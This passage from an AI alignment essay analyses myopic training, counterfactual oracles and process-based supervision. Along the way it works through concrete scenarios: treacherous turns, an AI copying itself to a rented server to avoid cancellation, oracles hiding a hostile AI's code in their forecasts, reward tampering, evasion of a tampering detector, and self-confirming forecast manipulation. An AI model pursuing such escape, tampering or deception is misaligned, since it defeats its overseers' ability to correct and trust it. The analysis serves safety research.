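The designers could let curiosity operate while the learner is working on a question, then cut all credit once it has answered, so that later rewards would not affect how it rated the answer. The cut has to cover every built-in reward, because leaving out even one gives the learner a reason to care how Alice reacts.

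### Whether the learner gains from erasure

Even without curiosity, the learner may have a stake in whether E happens. With g(o) = o² and no extra term, Armstrong and O'Rourke's scoring formula is 2Fo − o². It has the same best answer as −(F − o)² but gives that answer a different expected score. The expected score is the square of the expected profit under 2Fo − o², and minus the variance, which measures how uncertain the profit is, under −(F − o)².

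Suppose the learner expects a profit of 6, with a standard deviation of 2.

| | 2Fo − o² | −(F − o)² |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score if the system erases the answer | 36 | −4 |
| Reward if Alice reads the answer | 0 | 0 |
| What the learner prefers | Erasure | A reader |
| What it would like F to be | Large | Predictable |

These preferences do no harm while the learner can't influence E or F. But if it found a way to raise the chance of erasure from 1% to 2%, its expected reward under 2Fo − o² would double, from 0.36 to 0.72. Under −(F − o)², its expected loss would double, from 0.04 to 0.08, so it would look for a way to make erasures rarer.

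A learner that answers thousands of questions has more chances to do this than an oracle that answers one. It can look for patterns in the random device, and it may affect which questions Alice asks. Under 2Fo − o², its expected score would rise from 36 to 360,000 if she asked for the profit in cents instead of dollars.

The learner may also be able to influence the profit, F. Nobody reads an erased answer, but the learner's other answers can still affect the company before the profit is known. Under 2Fo − o², raising the profit from 6 to 10 would raise the expected score from 36 to 100. Under −(F − o)², the learner would benefit from making the profit easier to predict, for example by bankrupting the company.

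No proper scoring rule makes the learner indifferent to erasure in every case. Suppose the learner gets zero reward when Alice reads its answer, and a rule also gives it an expected reward of zero after erasure, both when it is sure the profit will be 4 and when it is sure the profit will be 8. If it thinks 4 and 8 are equally likely, it must expect less than zero after erasure, because a proper scoring rule that rewards accuracy gives a lower average reward for a less informed forecast. With squared error, it expects −4. Skipping the update when Alice reads the answer should weaken any preference for or against erasure, because the learner then never receives the zero it would compare with its reward after erasure.

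The formula also matters when the learner chooses what to forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider asking the learner which of several outcomes is most likely and how likely it is. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and F is 1 if the outcome the learner names occurs and 0 if not. Under 2Fo − o², giving the honest probability for each outcome earns 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01 on average, so the learner names the most likely one. Under −(F − o)², it earns −0.24, −0.21 and −0.09, so the learner names the least likely one. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require a function g that always increases here.

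### Cooperation across episodes and between oracles

Trazzi's most serious objection was that an intelligent oracle would know that a nearly identical version of itself would soon face a similar question. If it wanted that version to succeed, it would still have a reason to escape. After some discussion, he accepted that an oracle wouldn't care about later versions if it considered only how its answer affects its current reward.

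A brain-like learner is more closely connected to its successor, because tomorrow's version has its memories and value function. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that an oracle that cares about several answers could split a dangerous message across them, as two colluding low-bandwidth oracles could. A learner that remembers the first part can write the second without guessing what another oracle did.

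Dai, Christiano and others debated at length whether training would produce such a learner. A commenter called Ofer imagined an algorithm that scrambles a model's settings whenever the model fails an episode and leaves them alone when it succeeds. If the algorithm runs for long enough, it ends up with a model that succeeds in every later episode, perhaps because the model's earlier answers made the later questions easier. The algorithm therefore favours planning across episodes, even though each update depends on only one episode.

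Ofer later withdrew the argument as it applied to gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a neural network in small steps, but thought it might still hold for evolutionary algorithms. Christiano said that most algorithms in use are known to optimise the reward within each episode, at least roughly. To check for unintended aims, he suggested asking whether a behaviour makes training more likely to produce a model that has it. Ofer's algorithm clearly favours behaviour that raises later rewards in this way, but ordinary reinforcement learning has no obvious mechanism for doing so.

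Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, was less reassured. He thought training might find an agent that cares about later episodes more easily than one that stops caring at an artificial boundary. He considered this especially likely in the real world, where an agent's actions in one episode can affect the next. Dai replied that gradient descent should keep reducing an oracle's concern for later episodes, because that concern makes it less accurate in the current one. Hubinger's point applies strongly to a brain-like learner whose episodes exist only in the update rule. Dai's reply depends on frequent corrections, but a learner with an erasure rate of 1% gets few.

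Separate oracles can also cooperate without communicating. Armstrong has acknowledged that two counterfactual oracles could defeat his design if each expected the other to reason as it did. Each would include in its answer the design of a hostile AI that would reward the other one. They could hide the design in the last digits of their forecasts, reducing accuracy only slightly. Whether they would depends on how they make decisions and on the precautions around them.

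Another commenter argued that accurate prediction alone could cause the same failure. Suppose one oracle forecasts share prices and the other crop yields, and each predicts a world in which its own answer stays hidden but the other's is public. If the share-price forecast contains the code for a hostile AI that then takes control of the harvest, the crop oracle's most accurate forecast is whatever yields that AI would produce, and those numbers may contain its code again. The share-price oracle is in the same position, so each forecast makes the other accurate, even though neither oracle is trying to escape.

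As a remedy, the commenter proposed that each oracle also treat every similar oracle's answer as blank. The oracle would have to find every process in its world model that computes what it computes, which the commenter conceded might be hard to specify formally. This would be even harder for a learner that keeps changing, since a copy saved in January may no longer compute the same thing as the learner in April.

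## Whether planning restores long-range aims

A brain-like learner could have long-range aims even if its designers made the reward perfectly short-sighted. This would require that credit stop at the end of each step, that the auditors rate fairly, and that no other reward reach the learner. Even then, the learner would choose plans with its value function, which is only an estimate built from past rewards, so its aims could reach further than the reward does.

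In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes accepts that cutting credit between steps prevents training from gradually reinforcing small deceptions into larger ones. But Byrnes thinks a brain-like learner trained on audits could still make what alignment researchers call a *treacherous turn*. It might behave perfectly throughout training while planning towards a long-term goal that nobody meant to give it, then try to seize power the first time it expects to succeed.

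### From audits to results

His argument has four steps, which the lidar project can illustrate:

1. An auditor who rates a proposal thinks about what would happen if someone carried it out. She gives an email to a supplier a high rating because she expects it to lead to a cheaper laser.
2. The learner does better in audits if it can predict her rating, so it learns to predict what she expects. Her expectations are usually somewhere near the truth, which makes the learner's own forecast of the project a good guide to the rating.
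3. The forecast therefore rises and falls with the reward. When a high rating arrives, the thought "this will make the laser cheaper" is active alongside "she will like this", and credit assignment can raise the value of both.
4. The learner now wants a cheaper laser as well as a good audit, although nobody has rewarded it for a cheaper laser and no credit has passed between steps.

Byrnes expects the learner to end up with at least some desires of this kind, among others.

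Training weakens a long-range aim only when that aim conflicts with getting good audits. If the learner accepts a worse audit today for the sake of a cheaper laser next year, it earns less reward than its value function predicted, and the correction weakens its desire for the laser. Byrnes concedes this, provided the designers set up the training properly. But as long as wanting a cheaper laser leads to proposals that auditors like, every good rating strengthens that desire.

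*Non-myopia stories* lists six ways short-sighted training could produce far-sighted systems. In one, the training objective itself depends on an estimate of future consequences, and an overseer's approval is such an estimate. Designers can't avoid this problem by choosing an overseer who ignores the future, because her ratings would be useless for any project longer than one step. In others, a model might copy the long-term aims of the people it simulates, or training might favour long-term goals because they are simpler.

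### A plan that scores 0.2 and 1.0

A small example shows why past ratings don't settle what the learner wants. Suppose the value function scores each plan on how well the next audit will go and on how well the project will go later. If w is the weight on later success, then:

value = (1 − w) × next audit + w × later success

In training, the two scores always agreed. If a plan scored 0.7 on both, its value was 0.7 whatever w was. The auditor also gave it 0.7, so there was no error to correct. A learner that cares only about audits would therefore have the same training record as one that cares only about the project.

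Now the learner thinks of a new plan, such as copying itself to a rented server so that nobody can cancel the project. The auditor would rate this plan 0.2, but it would ensure that the project succeeds, so it scores 1.0 for later success. The plan's value is 0.2 + 0.8w, which is more than 0.7 when w is greater than 0.625.

| Weight on later success (w) | Value of an ordinary plan | Value of the unusual plan | Choice |
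|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Ordinary |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Ordinary |
| 0.625 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Tie |
| 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.72 | Unusual |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.92 | Unusual |

The threshold falls as the learner gets better at planning. An audit score can't go above 1, but a project may succeed far beyond any in training. If the learner finds a plan that it scores at 5 for later success and the auditor would rate at 0.2, it chooses that plan once w passes about 0.10. A weaker planner with the same value function would never think of such a plan, so a mild interest in the project could look harmless for years.

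In practice, the two scores would sometimes disagree during training because the auditor and the learner have different information. Each disagreement favours the audit score, since the rating is the reward. If the learner could predict ratings perfectly, enough disagreements would reduce w to zero.

But the learner's predictions of ratings are uncertain, and its forecast of the project can improve them. Suppose its direct estimate of the rating is typically off by 0.1, an estimate based on the project's prospects is typically off by 0.2, and the two errors are independent. The best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its squared error, which gives 0.8 to the direct estimate and 0.2 to the one based on the project. Training for accuracy would then keep w near 0.2. At that weight, the plan that scores 5 would win, but the server plan would not.

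### Finders keepers

When several value functions predict past rewards equally well, Byrnes thinks the learner tends to keep the one it happens to find first, which he calls "finders keepers". A value function that already predicts the rewards produces no errors that would cause the learner to replace it.

The two-score example shows how this could happen. As long as the scores agree, each correction changes both weights by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same. If both weights start at zero, they end at 0.5 each, and the server plan loses. If an earlier lesson has already given later success a weight of 0.3, corrections stop at 0.35 for audits and 0.65 for later success, and the server plan wins, even though both learners end with the same record of ratings.

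In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes calls this problem path-dependence. An AGI's final desires may depend on its training environment, the concepts it learned earlier, or even the random seed used in training. Some researchers, including Turner, hope to work out which concepts an AI will learn in what order and plan its training accordingly. Byrnes doesn't think this is certain to fail. But he wants a strong reason to believe that an AI won't want to kill him, and he thinks guesses about what it will be thinking, and when, are too speculative to provide one.

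One of his own examples suggests that the order of learning could help the designers. He expects an AI to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because getting caught immediately changes how the other person behaves. By the same reasoning, the learner should come to value "she will like this" before "the laser will be cheaper next year", because the rating arrives soon after the proposal. If the first value persists, the learner will care mainly about audits, as its designers intended.

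An approval-directed agent may still care about more than its next rating. Byrnes notes in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem* that credit can go only to concepts that the world model contains. "The auditor thinks well of my work" is a more natural concept than "the rating of this proposal and no later one". A learner that values the auditor's good opinion has reason to care about next month's audits too, even though training never rewarded it for planning that far ahead.

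### Why correction may come too late

One audit of the server plan would do a lot to correct the learner with weights of 0.35 and 0.65. The learner values the plan at 0.72, but the auditor rates it 0.2. With a learning rate of one half, the correction cuts the weight on later success from 0.65 to 0.39. The learner then values the server plan at about 0.45 and the ordinary plan at 0.48, so it goes back to the ordinary plan. The audit causes no harm because auditors rate plans without carrying them out.

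If the operators check only 1% of proposals, however, the learner will carry out an average of 99 plans like this before an auditor sees one. Byrnes thinks the correction may come too late, because a single plan is enough if it puts the learner beyond the operators' control. A sufficiently capable planner can succeed on its first attempt at something very unlike anything it did in training.

Operators could instead think up dangerous plans and give them low ratings in advance, or set traps that tempt the AI to misbehave. Byrnes considers traps at least a plausible direction. But the AI might learn to dislike getting caught rather than to dislike dangerous plans. Operators can also rate only the plans they think of, and a strong planner will think of others.

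A learner that understands its own training might also avoid the experiences that would correct it. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". Byrnes's example is that he has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. A learner that wants a cheaper laser could see that proposing the server plan carries a 1% chance of an audit that would weaken this desire. It might not propose the plan until doing so seemed worth that risk.

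Byrnes thinks an AGI with desires about the distant future will try to protect them by default. He compares it to a man leading a years-long disarmament project who refuses a drug that would make him content with the world as it is. But he doesn't consider this inevitable, because people often welcome changes in their own desires as they get older.

### Practice at planning inside a step

A long-range desire is dangerous only if the learner can plan well enough to act on it. Byrnes thinks the learner could still develop that skill if it were rewarded for one proposal at a time, because it can do a great deal of planning before it makes a proposal.

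In the lidar project, the learner thinks for five hours before writing one email, which comes to 60,000 thoughts at 0.3 seconds each. It will write a better email if it divides the problem into parts, follows lines of thought that pay off hours later, invents new ways of working and notices what confuses it. It will also do better if it works out in detail how the audit will go. Credit passes freely between thoughts within a step, so a high rating reinforces all these skills. The ratings don't favour thinking that people could follow, because the auditors see only the email.

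The learner has practised these skills only in isolation, but Byrnes sees no natural barrier that would stop it from using them elsewhere. He tentatively compares its situation to ours if we were living in a simulation. Nobody would ever have rewarded us for influencing the world outside it, yet some people think about how to do so.

The risk depends on how much the learner can think before each proposal. Byrnes worries more about an hour of thinking with a large scratchpad and a stored copy of the internet than about a single pass through the language model GPT-4, and less still about a single pass through the much weaker GPT-2. He can't say where the danger begins. If designers allowed only a little hidden thinking per step, he would stop worrying about treacherous turns, but he would doubt that the AI could do much useful work.

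### The same problem for an oracle

A counterfactual oracle earns the most reward when its forecast matches the recorded profit, whether or not the outcome is good for anyone, and it doesn't have to predict an auditor's hopes for a project. It therefore has less reason to start wanting the company to do well, but it may come to value its forecasts coming true.

On questions where publishing the answer changes nothing, an oracle that wants its forecasts to come true gives the same answers as one with the desire its designers intended. But when Alice publishes a forecast, the first oracle would have a reason to affect the company's profit months after its episode ended. If the system skips the update whenever Alice reads an answer, this desire goes uncorrected in 99% of episodes.

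### How likely the failure is

Karnofsky is more optimistic than Byrnes about goal misgeneralisation. *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA* quotes him as agreeing that it could still cause trouble under process-based supervision. But he considers this "noticeably less likely" than trouble from training that rewards an AI for pursuing unintended outcomes. He also gives significant weight to the possibility that nobody finds a good way to train an AI's internal motives and the feared failure still never happens. Byrnes still thinks goal misgeneralisation is a massive problem that needs its own solution, probably through methods that act on the motives directly.

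Karnofsky and Byrnes agree more about outcome-based reward. If the reward depended on how the project turned out, the server plan would earn 1.0, and training would push w towards 1. Audits push w down whenever the two scores conflict. Karnofsky suggested that audits may also make it less harmful for an AI to latch on to something that only correlates with the reward. Byrnes thinks this is possible, but says it would only mean that outcome-based reward is even worse. This comparison favors audits, but it gives no estimate of how often an audited learner would go wrong.

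In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes worries that designers might try and fail to build an AGI without long-range preferences, but he is much more concerned that they would succeed and the AGI would achieve little.

Byrnes also makes an exception for systems that learn almost entirely by imitation. He mostly sided with Karnofsky, who debated the alignment researcher Nate Soares about a hypothetical AI that gets more than 99.999% of its training from human-written text and the rest from reinforcement learning. Byrnes thinks such an AI would plan only when both its goals and its methods were typical of people, and a coup against humanity is not typical. He credits this to imitation rather than audits. Rewarding long stretches of hidden thinking would weaken the effect, because the AI would learn methods that no person uses.

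Byrnes doubts that anyone could build transformative AI this way. He makes an exception that partly covers today's language models but does not cover a brain-like learner.

### Evidence from language models

Most of the newer work on this question concerns language models, and much of it is argument rather than experiment. Farquhar and colleagues showed that short-sighted training changes agents' behaviour, but they did not test which aims the agents had learned. Their language model tasks had only two steps, so the model had no later project to pursue. In the grid task, training removed the habit of blocking the camera, but blocking it earned the agent less reward under MONA. Byrnes already accepts that training corrects this kind of behaviour. He worries about a long-range aim that does not reduce the learner's reward during training.

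Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind acknowledge the gap in their blog post. They write that an agent's goals may differ from its reward, and that it might choose a single action that commits its future selves to those goals. Training doesn't reward this, but the kind of agent that does well for other reasons might also think it a good idea. The team doesn't think this is bound to happen, and expects developers to have finer control over how an agent relates to its future selves than people have over how they relate to theirs.

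A reader compared the problem to an economic model in which each generation looks after only its own interests and may try to restrict what the next can do. The reply was that the overseer is supposed to keep such conflicts small by encouraging long-term plans, but a bad enough overseer might fail to.

*Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the kind of agent that short-sighted training is meant to produce. It calls this agent a "return-on-the-action seeker", because the agent cares only about how strongly training will reinforce its current action. The post suggests using MONA to create such agents on purpose. They might be safer than agents that care about a whole episode, because taking over the world in a single action would be nearly impossible.

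The post also gives a reason to expect short-sighted aims. An AI that behaves well only to serve a distant goal must also check whether good behaviour is still the best way to reach that goal. If the answer never changes during training, the check serves no purpose and may gradually disappear. This is a good argument against expecting an AI that secretly bides its time. It applies less to Byrnes's learner, which values later success directly, because that desire contributes to the value of every plan the learner considers.

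Redwood also points out that training often can't select between similar aims. Developers usually give a language model one reward at the end of an episode, so caring about the current action and caring about the whole episode lead to the same behaviour, just as every value of w did in the example. In an earlier post, Redwood makes the same point about a wider range of motives, including a desire for reward, an almost arbitrary long-term goal and a mixture of habits, each of which can produce behaviour that reinforcement learning favours.

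Short-sighted aims might also fail to last. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that one running copy of a model could adopt an ambitious goal while working on a task and pass it to other copies through stored memory, shared context or further training. The goal might need to arise only once. A brain-like learner would not need to pass the goal on, because it keeps its memories and value function from one step to the next.

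Redwood Research also suggests that an outsider could influence a short-sighted AI from a distance. Someone might promise to reinforce its current action years later, or to run many copies of it in simulations with different rewards. Developers can control the reward they give but can't stop other people from making such offers. A learner that cares only about its current action might still respond, because it may not care when the reinforcement arrives.

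A direct test of Byrnes's argument would train a model with audits on tasks where good ratings and later success always go together, then offer it a plan that the auditor would rate lower but that would help the project more. Results from current language models would be only weak evidence about a brain-like learner.

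## Whether planning restores manipulation of the judge

A learner that cares only about its next rating has no long-term project to protect, but it still has a reason to influence the auditor who gives the rating. Planning makes this easier, because a learner that can predict her reactions can compare many ways of presenting a proposal before she sees any of them. It may also work out that the rating is a stored number, which it could try to change directly.

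### Three kinds of influence

The mildest kind of manipulation is a proposal that looks better than it is. In the lidar project, the learner might recommend a supplier without mentioning a known fault in the supplier's parts. This changes only the auditor's opinion of that proposal.

An agent that acts before the overseer enters a rating can also change that rating. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied he is. The assistant can raise its score by being useful, or by gradually turning him into someone who gives high scores.

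The third kind is control of the reward channel, where the agent alters the record of the overseer's opinion before it reaches the learning algorithm but doesn't change the opinion itself.

Christiano touched on the second kind in his 2014 essay. He claimed that an Arthur that learns from examples would not try to manipulate Hugh's later ratings, then added in brackets that the ratings Arthur expects depend on its predictions about itself, because what Hugh does later depends on what Arthur does now.

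What Arthur does can depend on that qualification. Suppose Hugh enters his ratings each evening from his notes on the day. Arthur can file an honest report, or it can rewrite the notes to make the day look like a great success.

| Action | Hugh's rating if his notes are intact | Hugh's rating if Arthur has rewritten them |
|---|---|---|
| File an honest report | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Rewrite the notes | 0.2 | 0.95 |

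If Arthur expects to file the report, it also expects Hugh's notes to be intact, so filing has the higher rating and Arthur files the report. If Arthur expects to rewrite the notes, it expects Hugh to rate both actions from the rewritten version, so rewriting has the higher rating and Arthur rewrites them. Each expectation confirms itself, like a forecast of 10.5 for the company. Arthur isn't trying to deceive Hugh in either case, but the rule doesn't determine which expectation it starts from. An ordinary learner that tried both actions would receive 0.8 for filing the report and 0.95 for rewriting the notes, and would learn to rewrite them.

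### What rating before execution removes

Under process-based supervision, auditors rate a proposal before anyone carries it out, so taking an action can no longer raise its rating. Hugh's notes would still be intact when he judged the plan to rewrite them, and he would give the plan 0.2.

A rewrite that the operators let through on Monday without an audit may still raise Hugh's ratings on Tuesday. Credit therefore also has to stop at the end of each step, so that Tuesday's ratings don't reinforce Monday's action. With both measures in place, training never rewards the learner for changing what an overseer will later think.

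The same reasoning covers the reward channel, provided the learner also thinks in isolation. Auditors can give a low rating to a proposal to edit the ratings file, but a learner that can reach the file while thinking could edit it without proposing anything. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes expects ordinary security to prevent accidental escapes, but thinks it would probably be very hard to contain a learner that is trying to get out.

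In his argument with Shah, Ngo also thought accidental tampering unlikely. He concluded that an agent that gets into its training code will have known what it was doing and wanted to do it, so designers need to prevent it from wanting to. A brain-like learner can certainly gain the knowledge, since its world model may learn by reading how ratings reach the training process. It is less certain that the learner would want to tamper. If it has never received a reward by tampering, it could be mostly indifferent to it, as Byrnes is to cocaine. Language-model agents can take an interest in their judges, however. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents that attacked an outside company during a test seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

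Rating proposals before they are executed does not stop the auditor from overrating those that look better than they are. It may even make this more likely, because the auditor has no results to check the learner's claims against.

### Rating an action the agent didn't take

Auditing before execution means that the system has to wait for the auditor. Uesato and colleagues offer a way to avoid the wait, which they call *decoupled approval*. In each situation, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy (its current probabilities of choosing each action). It carries out one of them, a, and asks the overseer to rate the other, k. It then learns only from the rating of k:

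θ ← θ + α × d × ∇ log π(k | s)

Here θ stands for the settings of the agent's network, and π(k | s) is the probability that it chooses k in situation s. The term ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction to adjust the settings to make k more likely. The rating that reaches the agent is d, which may differ from the one the overseer gave. The same formula with a in place of k describes an ordinary learner that treats approval as its reward.

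Suppose an agent can do its work, which the overseer rates 0.8, or press a button, which she rates 0.3. Pressing the button adds 5 to the next rating. The agent currently presses it 20% of the time.

| Action | Overseer's rating | Average rating received by an ordinary learner | Average rating received with decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Press the button | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.3 |

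The ordinary learner gets a rating of 5.3 whenever it presses the button, so it presses more often. With decoupling, the button is down in 20% of cases whichever action the agent asks about, which adds 1 to both average ratings and leaves the true difference of 0.5 between them. On average, the update depends only on such differences, so the agent learns to work. This holds for any size of bonus, and the overseer doesn't need to know that the button exists.

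Uesato and colleagues prove this for tampering that adds the same amount to every rating, whichever action the agent asks about. They also adapt the method to Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how good each action is. This version needs an extra correction because the agent asks more often about the actions it favours. Without the correction, the agent can learn to tamper even if the action it takes is independent of the one it asks about.

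They tested both versions in a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks stands for the rating, so an agent can change the rating by pushing or throwing a block. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each. It can also stand on a sensor that unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10 points, which ends the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the rating received was ever more than 10 away from the true one.

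| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Short-sighted approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Short-sighted approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning from rewards it can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

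Most of the improvement comes from short-sightedness. The agents with short-sighted approval gathered apples as intended and never went out of their way to tamper, but if they passed a block, they threw it to raise their score and then went back to the apples. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. With policy gradient, the tampering rate fell to 6%, the same as for the agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks and presumably bumped into them.

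The researchers trained the detector, a neural network, on labelled examples of tampering, and it missed no tampering by an ordinary agent it hadn't seen before. But when they trained a new agent against it, the agent learned to go back and forth between the blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

These results come from a simple world with an idealised overseer. The approval came from a network that the researchers had trained on the true rewards, and each figure is an average of two runs, which typically took about 100 million steps. A human overseer would also find decoupled ratings harder to give, since she would have to judge an action that nobody took and whose results she would never see.

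The mathematical assumption is also strong, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. It fails for actions they call self-aggrandising, which raise only their own ratings. Suppose the button adds 5 only when the overseer is rating button-pressing. An agent that presses it 20% of the time receives an average of 0.3 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.3 for pressing, against 0.8 for work, and learns to press more. An agent that presses it 5% of the time receives 0.55 for pressing and learns to press less. Pressing and work are rated equally at 10%. The researchers suspect that their method still works if self-aggrandising actions are rare enough, but they leave this for others to examine.

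A planner makes it harder to keep manipulative actions rare. Decoupling depends on the action taken being different from the action rated, and a good planner that thinks about the same situation twice may well arrive at the same plan. The overseer then rates the action that is affecting her judgement.

If a high rating arrives after the learner has moved a block, Byrnes's account of credit assignment also implies that the concept "the block has moved" may gain value because it is active at that moment, even though the rating was for something else. To prevent this, the designers would have to credit only the thoughts that produced k, perhaps by storing and replaying them.

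Farquhar and colleagues' MONA, which came from the same laboratory about four years later, also relies on short-sighted approval, but its overseer rates the actions the agent takes, so it depends on people to catch tampering that fits within a single step. Uesato and colleagues had warned that real overseers would find it easiest to rate large steps, such as instructions to a lower-level program, and that one large step can set off a long series of small actions that ends in tampering.

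### Turner's objection to aiming at a verdict

Decoupling protects a rating from the agent's actions, but the overseer still has to read the proposal, which can mislead her. Turner argued in 2022 that designers should give up on any scheme that motivates an agent to get a high score from a judge, including approval-directed agents.

Turner describes a mother who wants her son to do well at school. She could make him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard, or she could make him care about working hard. The first child has a reason to look for behaviour that she would mistake for hard work, and the second doesn't. Turner calls the first pattern *grader optimisation*. The child can search for errors in his mother's judgement without interfering with her. An agent could likewise search for plans that Albert Einstein would mistakenly rate highly, even though Einstein is dead.

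Turner also compares two people who are obsessed with diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white. He thinks both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent, but an AI that wanted its plans to receive a high diamond score would not, because the highest-scoring plan would be one that fooled the scorer. On this view, slightly wrong values can still lead to roughly the right result, but a judge that badly overrates even one plan can ruin the result. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a judge that is secure against an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the judge is somewhat smarter.

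The danger grows with the number of options. Turner expects the problem to be fairly mild if an approval-directed agent chooses from a small set of actions, but serious if an action can be three paragraphs of English. The emails in the lidar project would be actions of the second kind.

Shah replied that Turner was comparing an imperfect judge with a perfect set of values, when instilling values can go wrong too. The mother might get a child who values doing hard things, signs up for harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. A designer who wants an AI to value diamonds might mistakenly reward it for producing pictures of them. Shah also argued that the judge can have flaws as long as the agent can't exploit them. In the end, Turner still thought it much harder to get good results from an agent that aims for a good verdict from a judge, while Shah thought both approaches were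 hard.

Byrnes thought Turner was really arguing against a simple judge that never changes, can't mark a plan down for being sketchy, and faces an enormous range of plans. He also doubted that giving the AI its own values removes the conflict. If the AI's idea of a diamond differs from the programmer's, it will pursue what it considers a clever way to make diamonds but she considers an exploit. The conflict is "just off-stage" because the description of the system no longer includes the programmer.

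Dai suggested that an AI that doesn't search for the highest-scoring plan might lose to a competing AI that does. Turner answered that looking for plans that would fool one's own evaluation wastes effort, and that a sensible planner considers a few promising options and avoids the rest. Dai pointed out that people plan this way and still talk themselves into cults and crazy ideologies. Turner accepted that dangerous thoughts might be more common than he had assumed, but did not think this affected his main point.

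For a brain-like learner, much depends on Turner's distinction between rewarding an agent with ratings and producing an agent that aims at ratings. The value function determines whether the first leads to the second. But an approval-directed agent is *supposed* to aim at ratings, so the better the training works as intended, the more Turner's objection applies.

A learner that also cares about the project is partly protected. Let w be the weight on later success, as in the previous section. Suppose the learner thinks of a proposal that the auditor would mistakenly rate as perfect (1.0) but that would do the project little good (0.1). Its value is (1 − w) × 1.0 + w × 0.1, or 1 − 0.9w, so it beats an ordinary plan worth 0.7 when w is below one third. The plan to copy itself to a server wins when w is above 0.625. A learner with w between one third and 0.625 turns down both plans.

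The training does not target that range, however, and better planning shrinks it. A more capable learner may find a misleading proposal that harms the project less, or a power-seeking plan that helps the project more. If it finds good enough versions of both, every value of w leads to one failure or the other.

### How bad it is to mislead an auditor

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes describes how a learner would develop a habit of misleading its auditors. Auditors give better ratings when they understand why the learner proposes a step, so it learns to explain itself. The explanations become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and finally turn into disinformation about matters the auditors can't check. Byrnes still thinks this is "much less bad" than manipulating the auditors into helping the AI escape, and he tentatively accepts Karnofsky's argument that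 such a habit won't lead to an AI that people can't control.

There is a good case for limiting the learner's goal to a high rating for one proposal. Such a learner has nothing left to pursue once the audit ends, so it has little reason to seek money, copies of itself or more time. If the operators discover that they have been overrating a certain kind of explanation, they can change how they audit, and the learner has no reason to resist because later audits don't affect its goal.

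But that judgement is about the learner's motives, and a proposal can do damage whatever the motive behind it. A faulty design for a car's brakes is just as dangerous if its author only wanted a good mark. So Farquhar and colleagues' advice to keep steps small enough that no single one can do unacceptable damage applies here too. Misleading proposals also make the audits unreliable as evidence, because operators who see excellent ratings can't tell whether the work is getting better or the explanations are just getting more persuasive.

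Byrnes himself also worries that a learner that practises a narrow and fairly harmless kind of manipulation, working out in detail how an audit will go, may become skilled at other kinds. If the learner also has a long-range aim of the sort he expects, it will already know how to get a dangerous proposal past the people who check it. His comparison seems right for a learner whose aims end with the audit, but much less reassuring if its aims extend further.

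### An oracle that wants its forecasts to come true

Uesato and colleagues note that counterfactual oracles use similar decoupling, since an answer that a human supervisor sees is never used as training feedback. The oracle's judge is also harder to manipulate, because it is a program that only subtracts one number from another.

All this describes the reward, but a brain-like learner chooses its answers with its value function. The learner may come to value its forecasts coming true, when the intended aim is to give forecasts that would be accurate if nobody read them.

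The two aims lead to different answers for the company whose profit is 6 if the forecast stays hidden and 4.2 + 0.6x if people read a forecast of x. With an erasure rate of 1%, a learner that wants its predictions to match what happens will try to make this average error as small as possible:

0.01 × (6 − x)² + 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6x − x)²

The first term covers the 1% of cases in which nobody reads the forecast, and the second covers the rest. The sum is smallest where its slope is zero:

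0.02 × (x − 6) = 0.792 × (4.2 − 0.4x)

This gives x = 3.4464 ÷ 0.3368, or about 10.2. When Alice publishes that forecast, the profit is about 10.3. The learner's average squared error is 0.19, compared with 3.2 if it had given the intended answer of 6. It achieves this lower error by changing the profit through its forecast.

The erasure rate determines how far the answer moves.

| Erasure rate | Forecast from a learner that wants its predictions to match what happens |
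|---|---|
| 100% | 6 |
| 50% | 6.6 |
| 10% | 8.7 |
| 1% | 10.2 |
| 0.01% | 10.5 |

An oracle with the intended aim would give 6 in every row. Armstrong advises making erasures rarer so that Alice is less tempted to ask again, but this makes the learner's forecasts worse. With an erasure rate of 1 in 10,000, the learner gives almost exactly the self-confirming answer that the design was meant to rule out.

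When the system erases a forecast of 10.2, the profit turns out to be 6 and the learner receives a reward of about −17.9. If the system updates the learner only after erasures, the value of answering 10.2 falls sharply, and one such score may be enough to make the learner give a lower forecast for this company. But the low score is also consistent with the aim that produced the forecast, because the prediction didn't match what happened. The learner can attribute the score to 1-in-100 bad luck and pursue the same aim on its next question, about a company whose forecast the system has never erased.

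## Rewarding thoughts as well as actions

An auditor who reads only a learner's proposal can't tell whether the learner wants to be honest or just wants to be believed. Both kinds of learner may send her the same proposal while thinking different things, and her rating doesn't depend on what they were thinking.

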